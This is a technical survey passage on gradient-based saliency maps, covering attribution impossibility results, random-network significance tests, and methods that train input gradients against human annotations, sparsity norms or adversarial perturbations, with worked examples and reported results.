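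The plain gradient distinguishes the two functions, and the theorem doesn't cover it because the gradient isn't complete. Its weakness is that it gives the slope at the input but not the total change from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that any summary of a model must give the same result for some pairs of different models. Their theorem is stronger because it applies to every local behaviour, but it shows only that misleading models exist, not that ordinary training often produces them.

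*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally accurate models, and decide the order of every pair. Suppose two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as two measurements of a patient's weight. Two equally accurate models can then rely mainly on different measurements. This is called the Rashomon property, and it is the theorem's only assumption. A faithful ranking puts a different measurement first for each model, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. The core proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean.

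How to resolve the conflict depends on what the user wants to explain. A user can give up stability to understand one particular network, but needs it to learn from the network which of two measurements matters in patients, and should then accept a tie between them.

### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents random networks as a general test for interpretability methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, researchers have obtained plausible saliency maps, features and circuits from networks with random weights.

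The proposed remedy is to run the same method on many random networks and compare the results. The researcher chooses a number T that measures how good an explanation is, then computes it for the trained network and for B random ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks whose T is at least as high) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05.

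*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than chance at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. In the language model Pythia-160M, probes for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45 per cent of the variance from the token embeddings alone. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, and the trained network's last layers did clearly better than the random ones. Probes can beat chance by using information already in the input, so beating chance does not show that the network computed the property.

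None of these experiments used saliency maps. For attributions, the suggested T is the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions. But an untrained network also responds to its input, and a good method should describe that response accurately. T could therefore be high for both the trained and the random networks, in which case the test would find nothing significant even in a faithful map. For gradient maps, the test is more useful when T measures something that only training could have produced, such as how much of the score falls on the digit in BlockMNIST.

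Several incompatible explanations of a network can fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem, and comparing with random networks doesn't solve it. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If B is removed, A alone reproduces the output, and if A is removed, B alone does. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally small. But setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, which the explanation using B alone fails to predict. A similar test on B rules out the explanation using A alone, leaving only the one that includes both units.

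In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations. Until someone finds them, the recommendation is to report every explanation that fits. Some researchers would reply that better methods will fix each failure in turn. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, are statistical remedies introduced case by case.

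### Which failures training could repair

Training can help where the network itself has an undesirable gradient. The clearest case is feature leakage, which adversarial training removed from BlockMNIST without reducing accuracy. Training can also target the small, fast wave directly by penalizing the size of the gradient. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues no longer applies if training makes its assumption about the models false. A network that is nearly linear between the baseline and the input can't behave like S₁, so its integrated gradients do indicate the local slope. However, such a network can't represent functions like S₁ even where the task requires them.

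Training can't fix a saliency map that hardly depends on the weights. If Guided Backprop produces the same map for a trained network and a random one, further training won't make the map informative, and the user needs a different method. Similarly, when a saturated softmax makes the gradient close to zero, a penalty on that gradient has almost no effect.

Training on logit gradients can hide a network's reliance on a shortcut without removing it. Suppose x₂ is a shortcut and the logits are 2x₁ + 5x₂ and 0. A penalty on the first logit's gradient with respect to x₂ is meant to stop the network from using x₂, but the network can reduce the penalty to zero by subtracting 5x₂ from both logits. The logits become 2x₁ and −5x₂, and every probability stays the same. Penalising the gradient of the difference between the logits prevents this, because that gradient is (2, 5) both before and after the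 subtraction.

Fixing the remaining failures requires information that the network and its gradients don't contain. A penalty can make the model rely on one of two correlated measurements over the other, but someone has to decide which one. Developers also can't learn from training which unsuspected shortcuts to look for. A mask that marks everything outside the bones as irrelevant would cover an unnoticed hospital tag, but not a shortcut within the bones.

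## Training gradients to fit human annotations

A developer who knows that one hospital's X-rays carry a tag can mark the tag on some training images and penalise the network for being sensitive to it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) built such a penalty from input gradients, and many later methods adapt it. Ross and colleagues chose to ask for small gradients in the irrelevant parts of an input rather than large gradients in the relevant parts, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

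### The loss, term by term

For class k of training example n, let pₙₖ be the predicted probability and let yₙₖ be 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise. Let Aₙd be 1 if the annotator marks input d of that example as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σd (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss, which is low when the correct class has a high probability. The last term is weight decay, which keeps the weights θ small. The middle term adds up the log-probabilities of all the classes, differentiates that sum with respect to each input, and squares the derivatives under the mask. An example without a mask adds nothing to this term, so the annotator can mark only some of the images. If the mask covers every input, the term becomes a general gradient penalty like Drucker and Le Cun's.

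The penalty discourages the model from using a marked input but doesn't forbid it. Ross and colleagues preferred this to deleting the marked inputs because human masks can be imprecise. They chose log-probabilities because these worked best in practice. Summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at the decision boundary.

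### A two-feature example

The choice of output to differentiate has a large effect even in a very small model. Suppose a logistic model predicts the first of two classes with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(2x₁ + 3x₂)),

and an annotator marks x₂ as irrelevant. The derivative of log p with respect to x₂ is 3(1 − p) and that of log(1 − p) is −3p, so the derivative of their sum is 3(1 − 2p). At the input (1, 1), p is 0.993 and the squared derivative is about 8.8. At (0, 0), p is 0.5, the two derivatives cancel and the penalty is zero, although the weight on x₂ is still 3. Other outputs give different penalties for the same model.

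| Output differentiated | Penalty at (1, 1) | Penalty at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of both log-probabilities | 8.76 | 0 |
| Log-probability of the first class | 0.0004 | 2.25 |
| Probability of the first class | 0.0004 | 0.56 |
| Difference between the logits | 9 | 9 |

The summed log-probabilities give no penalty where the model is undecided, and the single-class outputs give almost none where it confidently predicts the first class. Only the difference between the logits penalizes a given weight equally at every input.

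The other outputs also let training lower the penalty without changing the weight on x₂. Adding −5 to the logit makes p equal to 0.5 at (1, 1), which removes the summed penalty there. Cross-entropy discourages this because it rises when the probability of the correct class falls. But a penalty on the log-probability of the correct class shrinks as that probability rises, and so does the cross-entropy, so nothing in the loss discourages lowering the penalty this way. A developer with two classes should therefore penalise the difference between the logits. With more classes, they should penalise the differences between the correct class's logit and the others, perhaps using one randomly chosen difference per step to limit computation.

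### Double backpropagation and its cost

Reducing the penalty requires computing how the input gradient would change with each weight. Double backpropagation does this by running the network forward and then backward to get the input gradient, while recording the backward pass as if it were further layers. The software then calculates the penalty and runs a second backward pass through everything it has recorded. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that if the penalty depends on the gradient along only one direction, a forward-mode pass can compute the slope in that direction directly, avoiding one of the backward passes.

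*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) treats the recorded computation as a network of twice the depth. For a network of L layers, an ordinary training step applies the layers' linear operations 2L − 1 times, while a step with a gradient penalty generally applies them 5L − 2 times. With 50 layers, the counts are 99 and 248. If the penalty is on the gradient of the loss itself, as in Drucker and Le Cun's method, the step can reuse some results, which reduces the 50-layer count to 199.

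Memory use also rises, because the software has to keep intermediate results from both passes. Attention makes this computationally demanding. *GradMem* (2026), which stores a language model's context by gradient descent, also has to differentiate through a backward pass. At 1,024 tokens, the backward computation took about 1,000 milliseconds and 60 gigabytes with the standard implementation, and about 600 milliseconds and 30 gigabytes with a specialised one.

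ReLU units cause a further difficulty because the penalty can leave their biases without a gradient. For a single unit with S = v · ReLU(wx + b), the input gradient is vw while the unit is on, and the penalty is v²w². The derivative of the penalty with respect to w is 2v²w, but its derivative with respect to b is zero. Lowering b far enough would switch the unit off and remove the penalty, but the penalty provides no training signal to do so. Etmann shows that the same holds for every bias in a deeper ReLU network if the penalty applies to a raw logit. With log-probabilities, biases do receive a signal, but only through the predicted probabilities. The penalty also jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, although averaging over a batch softens the jumps.

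A smooth activation function g replaces ReLU's on-off slope with g′(z), where z = wx + b. The penalty becomes (vw g′(z))², and its derivative with respect to b is 2v²w² g′(z)g″(z), which is generally nonzero. Training can then reduce the penalty by moving units towards flatter parts of the curve as well as by shrinking weights. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured the benefit by replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. Accuracy under attack rose by roughly 23 per cent for networks trained with a gradient penalty, but by only 1 per cent for adversarially trained networks, whose training doesn't need the second derivative.

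### Decoy MNIST

Ross and colleagues tested their loss on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. Each image has a grey 4 × 4 patch in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the brightness of the patch is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so the patch has a brightness of 180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7. In the test images, the brightness is random.

A small ReLU network trained on ordinary MNIST correctly classified 98 per cent of the training images and 96 per cent of the test images. Trained on Decoy MNIST, the same network reached 99.6 per cent on the training images but only 55 per cent on the test images. When masks marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level of the network trained on ordinary digits. This is direct evidence that the network's behaviour changed, because the shortcut does not work on the test images. The conditions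 were favourable, though, because the masks covered the whole shortcut and the digit alone was enough to solve the task.

A second dataset combined 30 measurements of breast tumours with four measurements of iris flowers that also predicted the label. Average accuracy fell from 92 to 81 per cent when the flower measurements were missing from the test set. Training with those four inputs marked irrelevant made accuracy almost the same with and without them.

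These experiments annotated every training example, but a third experiment needed far fewer annotations. Its images were five by five pixels, and two rules classified them equally well. Without annotations, the network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 examples, or 5 per cent of the dataset, made it learn the other rule. Fifty annotated examples were enough when every training batch included some of them.

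Choosing the penalty's strength, λ₁, by validation accuracy, as is usual, fails if the validation images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead raise λ₁ until the prediction loss and the penalty are of similar size, which took a λ₁ of 1,000 in most of their experiments. Changing λ₁ by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger value the network did no better than random guessing. A possible reason, suggested by the two-feature example, is that the penalty is zero when the network always gives every class the same probability.

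### Finding other explanations without annotations

When nobody knows where the shortcut is, the network's own gradients can supply the masks. Ross and colleagues call this find-another-explanation:

1. Train a network without masks.
2. For each training example, mark every input whose gradient is at least a fraction c of the largest one. They often used c = 0.67, which marked 2 to 5 per cent of the inputs.
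3. Train a new network with those inputs marked irrelevant.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the masks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

The method produces a series of networks that solve the task in different ways, and an expert chooses among them. On the five-by-five images, the first two networks learned the two rules and the third did no better than chance. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy of the one trained without patches, but by the last round some networks had started using the patches again. Test accuracy was unstable on a set of newsgroup messages. Because it relies on gradients, the method also can't mark an input that the network uses but whose gradient is small.

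### Graded importance maps

People can also mark how much each part of an image matters. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used maps from ClickMe, a game in which a player reveals parts of a photograph to a neural network that tries to recognise the object. A pixel's importance is the probability that players select it. The game produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

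Their training method, the neural harmonizer, compares these maps with the model's plain input gradient. It shrinks both maps to several resolutions, because a person's clicks are much coarser than a gradient. At each resolution it rescales both maps to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, sets negative values to zero, and penalises the distance between the two. The rescaling removes the need to decide how large a relevant gradient should be. But a gradient ten times larger everywhere gets the same penalty, and sensitivity in a region where the gradient is below average is not penalised. The harmonizer therefore changes which regions matter most, but the model could still rely weakly on a shortcut.

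Fel and colleagues measured alignment as the rank correlation between gradients and human maps, divided by the correlation of 0.66 between the maps of two groups of people. In a vision transformer (ViT), alignment rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and ImageNet accuracy improved by 4 per cent. Accuracy also improved for two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. Training these two networks with the same recipe but without the harmonizer only matched published results, so the recipe doesn't explain their improvement. Fel and colleagues don't describe a similar check for the ViT.

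Because the loss directly optimizes alignment, an experiment on behaviour is more informative than higher alignment. In one experiment, 199 people saw photographs with only part of the important region visible and had about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. As more pixels became visible, the harmonized ViT's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the ordinary ViT's, although the training loss didn't target this.

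### Plain and expected gradients

The plain gradient of a probability almost vanishes when the model is confident, as in the two-feature example, so a penalty on it can miss an input that the model relies on. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced it with expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many baselines:

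EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ].

Here the baseline x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Using many baselines avoids having to pick one, such as a black image, which would give black pixels zero attribution.

Let S be the probability p in the logistic model. At (1, 1), the plain gradient of S with respect to x₂ is 0.020. With (0, 0) as the only baseline, the expected gradient is 0.296, because the line between the two points crosses the steep part of the curve. At (0, 0) with (1, 1) as the baseline, the expected gradient is −0.296.

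Computing full integrated gradients at every training step would be too slow. Erion and colleagues instead draw one baseline and one α per example at each step, which adds a single gradient computation, and let the errors average out over training. One draw can be far from the true score, and in the logistic example it could give anything from 0.020 to 0.75. If the penalty squares these draws, its average is the square of the true score plus the variance of the draws. This is harmless for an input marked irrelevant, because the score and the variance should both be zero, but it would distort a penalty that pulls the score towards a nonzero value.

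A test with synthetic data kept the inputs with the highest positive scores and measured the model's output. Expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67, the plain gradient 0.10 and random scores 0.03. When the test ignored signs, expected gradients scored 0.91 and the plain gradient 0.84. The plain gradient seems to do badly mainly because its sign indicates which change to an input would raise the output, not whether the input's present value raises it.

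They trained networks to produce smooth or sparse attributions, without using masks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the smoothness penalty made a network more robust to noise, but the same penalty on plain gradients did not. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93 to 85 per cent, partly because the researchers allowed a drop of up to 10 per cent when choosing the penalty strength. Under a limit of 1 per cent, the gain in robustness was modest.

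### Losses for bounding boxes

Drawing a box around an object takes much less work than tracing its outline, but the box also contains background. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle et al., 2023) compares four losses for such boxes on two standard photograph datasets, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. A strip of four pixels can illustrate how the losses differ. The box covers the first two pixels, and the map's scores are (1, 0.1, 0.25, 0) after division by the largest value. The second pixel could be background inside the box.

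| Loss | Original map | Score outside the box removed | Box filled evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁: mean distance between map and box | 0.288 | 0.225 | 0.063 |
| Cross-entropy: mean of −log(score) inside the box | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Ross-style: squared scores outside the box | 0.063 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Energy: minus the share of positive score inside the box | −0.81 | −1 | −0.89 |

The L₁ and cross-entropy losses are lowest when the attribution map fills the whole box, including any background inside it, and cross-entropy does not penalize attribution outside the box. The Ross-style and energy losses are lowest when there is no attribution outside the box.

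Rao and colleagues found that the energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification accuracy and the share of positive attribution inside the boxes, while the L₁ loss gave the best overlap between the box and the thresholded map. Each loss did best on the measure it most resembles. On the test images that had finer outlines, they also found that the energy loss concentrated more of the attribution on the object within the box than the L₁ loss did.

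The energy loss also worked with inaccurate boxes. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50 per cent during training hardly changed its results but made those of the L₁ loss clearly worse. Annotating 1 per cent of the VOC training images (25 photographs) raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points and lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.3.

A mask that misses the object is more harmful than an enlarged box, which still contains it. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, describe a general segmentation model that outlined the surroundings of some dogs instead of the dogs. When they blurred everything outside a mask, five classifiers were more accurate with masks from a small network trained for the task than with the general model's masks. This is indirect evidence about guidance, because the experiment changed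 only the inputs of already trained classifiers.

ALIGN trains the mask network alongside the classifier and matches the classifier's GradCAM maps, which are not input gradients, to the masks. The mask network learns to keep the regions that make the classifier confident in the correct label. If a shortcut raises that confidence, the mask can include it, and no person checks the masks for shortcuts.

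### Guiding an inner layer

A map at the input is the most detailed, but computing it requires a backward pass through the whole network. Rao and colleagues found that guidance at the last convolutional layer improved the maps of every type of network they tried. The type of network mattered more at the input. An ordinary ResNet-50 guided by gradient times input placed 55.8 per cent of its positive attribution inside the annotated boxes, with an F1 score of 69.0 per cent. A B-cos network placed 71.7 per cent inside them, with an F1 score of 79.4 per cent. A B-cos map is the input multiplied by the network's effective weights for that input, not an ordinary gradient.

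Guiding a B-cos network's maps at a middle layer improved the maps at the input almost as much as guiding those directly, and training ran 1.7 times as fast. This may not hold for plain gradients. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* shows that when a ReLU network computes a raw score from the chosen layer's activations, the score's gradient depends on those activations only through which units are on. A penalty on that gradient therefore trains the layers above but gives the layers below no training signal. Multiplying the gradient by the activations restores the signal, and GradCAM includes such a product.

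On ordinary test images, where context still helps predict the label, Rao and colleagues usually found that better maps came with somewhat lower accuracy, as they expected. They looked for a benefit on Waterbirds-100, where every training image shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, but the test set mixes birds and backgrounds. With boxes on 1 per cent of the training images, the energy loss raised a B-cos network's accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4 to 56.1 per cent, and its overall accuracy from 68.7 to 71.2 per cent. The network evidently relied less on the background, though its accuracy on waterbirds on land was still close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

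### Masks that come free with synthetic images

Software that assembles a training image already knows where each pixel came from. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use this knowledge in place of human masks. CutMix, a common way to create extra training data, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. If M is 1 where the pixels come from photograph A and 0 where they come from photograph B, their penalty is

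‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇f_A + M ⊙ ∇f_B‖²,

where f_A and f_B are the logits of the two photographs' classes and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A dog's logit should not respond to pixels from a photograph of a car, or the car's logit to pixels from the dog's. The method also works with image generators that change the background, by marking the pixels that differ between the original and the edited picture.

These maps are true input gradients, but they are gradients of raw logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit could again lower the penalty without changing the predictions. Penalising the gradient of f_A − f_B instead would require a different mask, because both regions of the image should influence the difference.

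### Chest X-rays with several findings

In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) compute a separate GradCAM map for each abnormality present in a chest X-ray and compare it only with the boxes radiologists drew for that abnormality. If training merged all the boxes into one mask, the network could diagnose an enlarged heart from a lung lesion in the same image without being penalized. The penalty is the share of strong saliency, at least half the map's maximum, that falls outside the boxes. They average it within each abnormality first, so that common findings don't dominate.

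They trained four networks on 12,000 X-rays with 14 kinds of abnormality, using penalty strengths from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of saliency inside the correct boxes on 1,500 test images.

| Network | Inside boxes, no penalty | Strength 0.1 | Strength 1 | F1, no penalty | F1, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
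| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

The weakest penalty produced most of the improvement in the maps, while classification performance changed little. Faruqui and Dubey trained each configuration once, so the small differences in F1 could be due to chance.

The researchers used double backpropagation only for EfficientNet. For the three transformers, they treated the gradients inside GradCAM as constants, so the penalty could directly change the features but not their weights. The transformers' maps improved about as much as EfficientNet's, which suggests that changing a GradCAM map doesn't require the extra computation of double backpropagation.

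The same kind of map was used for training and evaluation, and the training and test images came from the same dataset, so steady F1 scores can't show whether the networks stopped using a shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a wider concern that guidance may make explanations look better without improving the decision process.

### A saliency reward for a vision-language model

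*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies guidance to models that answer questions about images in words, without differentiating the map. It computes the map by adding up each image token's direct contributions to a generated word's logit through the attention heads, using values the forward pass already produces rather than a gradient. To explain an answer, it traces these contributions through the model's written reasoning. It leaves out indirect effects to save computation.

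The model generates eight responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A response gets one point for a correct answer, one for the right format, and a fraction of a point equal to the share of saliency inside a box that marks the relevant part of the image. This share is only used to score finished responses, so training doesn't need second derivatives.

On held-out images, the share inside the boxes rose from 19.3 per cent in the original Qwen2.5-VL 7B model to 30.1 per cent. The same kind of training without the saliency reward reached 25.3 per cent, so the reward accounts for less than half of the increase. It also raised average performance on nine question-answering benchmarks by 1.5 per cent.

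Gong and colleagues then removed the rewards for correctness and format and trained on the saliency score alone. The average across the nine benchmarks was about 68, only 0.6 per cent below the full method and up from 66 before reward training. Rewarding the saliency map therefore improved the answers, even though training did not check whether they were correct. The model may have learned to use the image better. However, a response must follow the required format to earn a saliency score, so some of the gain could come from better formatting. Repeating the training with randomly placed boxes would help separate these explanations.

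## Training gradients to be smooth, sparse or stable without annotations

Annotation masks take work to draw, and they can't cover shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Some training methods instead impose a general condition on the input gradient of every training example, such as that it be small or sparse. Researchers hoped this would make gradient maps easier to read and networks harder to fool, and the two goals turned out to be mathematically related.

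### A penalty on the size of the gradient

The oldest condition is Drucker and Le Cun's penalty, which adds λ‖∇L‖² to the loss L. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez applied it to small convolutional networks that classify MNIST digits, house numbers (SVHN) and letters (notMNIST). They suspected that noisy gradient maps and adversarial examples (images slightly altered to cause an error) have the same cause, because many attacks follow the input gradient. If so, smoothing the map afterwards may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels.

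The penalised networks resisted attacks designed for other networks but remained vulnerable to those designed for them. Accuracy on normal images usually changed little, partly because Ross and Doshi-Velez only considered penalty strengths that kept it within about 3 per cent of its usual level. A training step took just over twice as long as usual, compared with nearly three times as long for adversarial training.

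Eleven people also viewed 30 altered digits each. Every image had caused a network to misclassify it as a chosen target digit. Without seeing the original label, the participants named the two digits they found most plausible. The network's mistake counted as reasonable if a participant named the target digit or found the image unrecognisable.

| Network | MNIST: target named first | MNIST: mistake reasonable | SVHN: target named first | SVHN: mistake reasonable |
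|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

Fooling the penalised network thus tended to require a change that people could see as a different digit. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the differences in reasonable mistakes had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. The experiment also doesn't test whether the gradient maps are faithful, because participants judged altered images rather than the maps. For the maps, Ross and Doshi-Velez gave examples that look smoother but made no quantitative claim.

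A recent comparison found that penalising input gradients had little effect on accuracy. In *DREG*, Martnishn (2026) trained small fully connected networks on eight datasets of images, text, tables and heart signals. Average accuracy was 76.36 per cent with an input-gradient penalty and 76.27 per cent with no regularisation. A penalty on the derivatives of each layer did slightly better, at 76.70 per cent. Martnishn didn't examine the networks' gradient maps.

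### Why adversarial training has a similar effect

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point in a small ball around each input. If the ball is small enough, the loss inside it is almost linear, so L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ, where g is the gradient of the loss at x. The largest possible value of g · δ for a change δ of size at most ε is ε times the dual norm of g, written ‖g‖\*. This gives

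max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖\*.

The dual norm depends on which norm limits the attacker's perturbation. For a gradient of (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, three common choices give different results.

| Limit on the change | Worst change | Increase in loss | Dual norm of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 per input (L∞) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 | Sum of absolute values (L1): 7 |
| Euclidean length at most 0.1 (L2) | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | Euclidean length (L2): 5 |
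| Absolute changes total at most 0.1 (L1) | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 | Largest absolute value (L∞): 4 |

To first order, adversarial training is a gradient penalty. It avoids double backpropagation because it finds the altered input and then trains on it like any other example. The approximation's error grows with the square of ε, the size of the change to the input. With larger changes, adversarial training also controls how the loss behaves further from x, while a gradient penalty only controls it near x.

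### Choosing a norm for sparse or grouped maps

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, used this duality to control how the maps look. The gradients (3, −4) and (5, 0) have the same Euclidean length, 5, but their L1 norms are 7 and 5. Training against an attack that limits the change to each pixel therefore penalises (3, −4), the more spread-out gradient, more heavily. The L1 norm tends to produce sparse maps because it pushes every nonzero entry towards zero equally hard, while the push from a squared L2 norm weakens as the entry shrinks.

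One way to get connected regions is to divide the image into patches and penalize the sum of the gradient's Euclidean lengths within each patch. With two patches of two pixels each, the gradient (3, 4 | 0, 0) has a penalty of 5, while (3, 0 | 4, 0) has a penalty of 7. The L1 norm is 7 for both, so it doesn't favor the gradient concentrated in one patch. The corresponding adversarial attack may change each patch by a Euclidean length of at most ε.

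A third penalty, the elastic net, is ε₁‖g‖₁ + ε₂‖g‖₂². The squared term should make the sparse pattern more stable. Here the attack changes pixel i by ε₁ · sign(gᵢ) + 2ε₂gᵢ, so pixels with larger gradients change more.

They trained an image classifier, EfficientNet, on ten ImageNet classes. The table shows selected results. The Gini index measures sparsity. The pixel test, which Shah and colleagues also used, compares how well new networks learn from the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels.

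| Training | Accuracy (%) | Gini index (%) | Pixel test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.04 | 46.53 | 1.81 |
| L1, ε = 0.01 | 90.46 | 56.73 | 2.95 |
| L1, ε = 0.10 | 78.85 | 65.53 | 1.97 |
| Patches, ε = 0.10 | 86.83 | 50.07 | 2.57 |
| Patches, ε = 1.00 | 83.80 | 52.70 | 0.40 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 87.67 | 57.35 | 3.24 |

The Gini index measures only how sparse the maps look. The pixel test measures whether the highlighted pixels contain useful information, though the original network may not have used it. The two measures diverge as the penalty grows. With the L1 penalty, a tenfold increase in ε made the maps sparser but removed most of the gain on the pixel test and lowered accuracy by more than 11 points.

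Gong and colleagues also compare their method with removing small values from an ordinary map. In their example, removing the values raised the map's Gini index from 42 to 72 per cent but cut its fidelity score to 17 per cent. The adversarially trained network's map had a Gini index of 70 per cent and a fidelity score of 100 per cent. However, the score measures fidelity to a network's own plain gradient, and this second map is that gradient, so it scores 100 per cent by construction.

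When they added the same penalties directly to the loss, the example maps stayed unstructured, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising such a loss. Two objectives that agree to first order can therefore produce quite different networks.

### Attributions that stay stable nearby

An attacker can also leave the prediction alone and change the map. Small alterations to an image, invisible to a person, can move the highlighted region somewhere else entirely. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, train against this by minimising

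L(x) + λ max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁,

where the maximum is over points x′ close to x. IG(x, x′) contains the integrated gradients of the loss along the line from x to x′, so it divides the change in loss among the pixels.

This objective links the earlier ones. The attributions sum to L(x′) − L(x) by completeness, so if a plain sum replaces the norm and λ is 1, the objective becomes the worst loss near x, which ordinary adversarial training minimizes. A sum lets attributions cancel, so if one pixel raises the loss by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, the sum is 0 but the norm is 1. Approximating the integral by the gradient at x alone turns the objective into a gradient penalty.

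Chen and colleagues tested this version, IG-NORM, and another, IG-SUM-NORM, which adds the norm to the adversarial loss. They attacked the maps of correctly classified test images and counted how many of the most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for photographs of flowers and the top 100 for pictures of clothing.

| Training | Flowers: accuracy (%) | Flowers: pixels unchanged (%) | Clothing: accuracy (%) | Clothing: pixels unchanged (%) |
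|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.76 | 8.12 | 90.86 | 39.01 |
| Adversarial | 83.82 | 55.87 | 85.73 | 46.12 |
| IG-NORM | 85.29 | 64.68 | 85.13 | 59.22 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 82.35 | 66.33 | 85.44 | 72.08 |

On the flower images, adversarial training alone gave most of the improvement. On MNIST, the attribution term was still between 10 and 20 at the end of training, when the ordinary loss was about 1, and training became unstable in deeper networks. Results might improve with better optimisation.

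Stability is different from faithfulness. A map that always highlighted the centre of the image, regardless of the network, would be perfectly stable. An unstable map may accurately describe a network whose gradient changes quickly. Chen and colleagues accept that a stable attribution can be wrong, but argue that nobody can trust a brittle one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* that a network can keep a stable map while relying on a spurious feature. They therefore combine stability with a second loss that compares the map with a mask of the relevant region.

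### Predictions that survive masking

Saliency guided training uses the gradient only to choose which inputs to remove. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo repeat these steps for each batch:

1. Compute the gradient of the output and rank the inputs by it.
2. Replace the k lowest-ranked inputs to make a masked copy x̃. In images, random values replace the pixels, and in text, the preceding high-ranked word replaces a low-ranked one.
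3. Minimise L(x) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)), where f gives the predicted probabilities.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if masking doesn't change the predicted probabilities. If masking changes them from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

Masking can detect dependence that a gradient penalty misses. An input that holds a unit in its flat region has no gradient through that unit. If masking the input activates the unit and changes the prediction, the KL term rises and training pushes the network to rely less on that input.

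On CIFAR-10, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 75 seconds instead of 24, and the number of epochs rose from 118 to 124, so total training time more than tripled. Memory use doubled. Ismail and colleagues report that accuracy did not fall.

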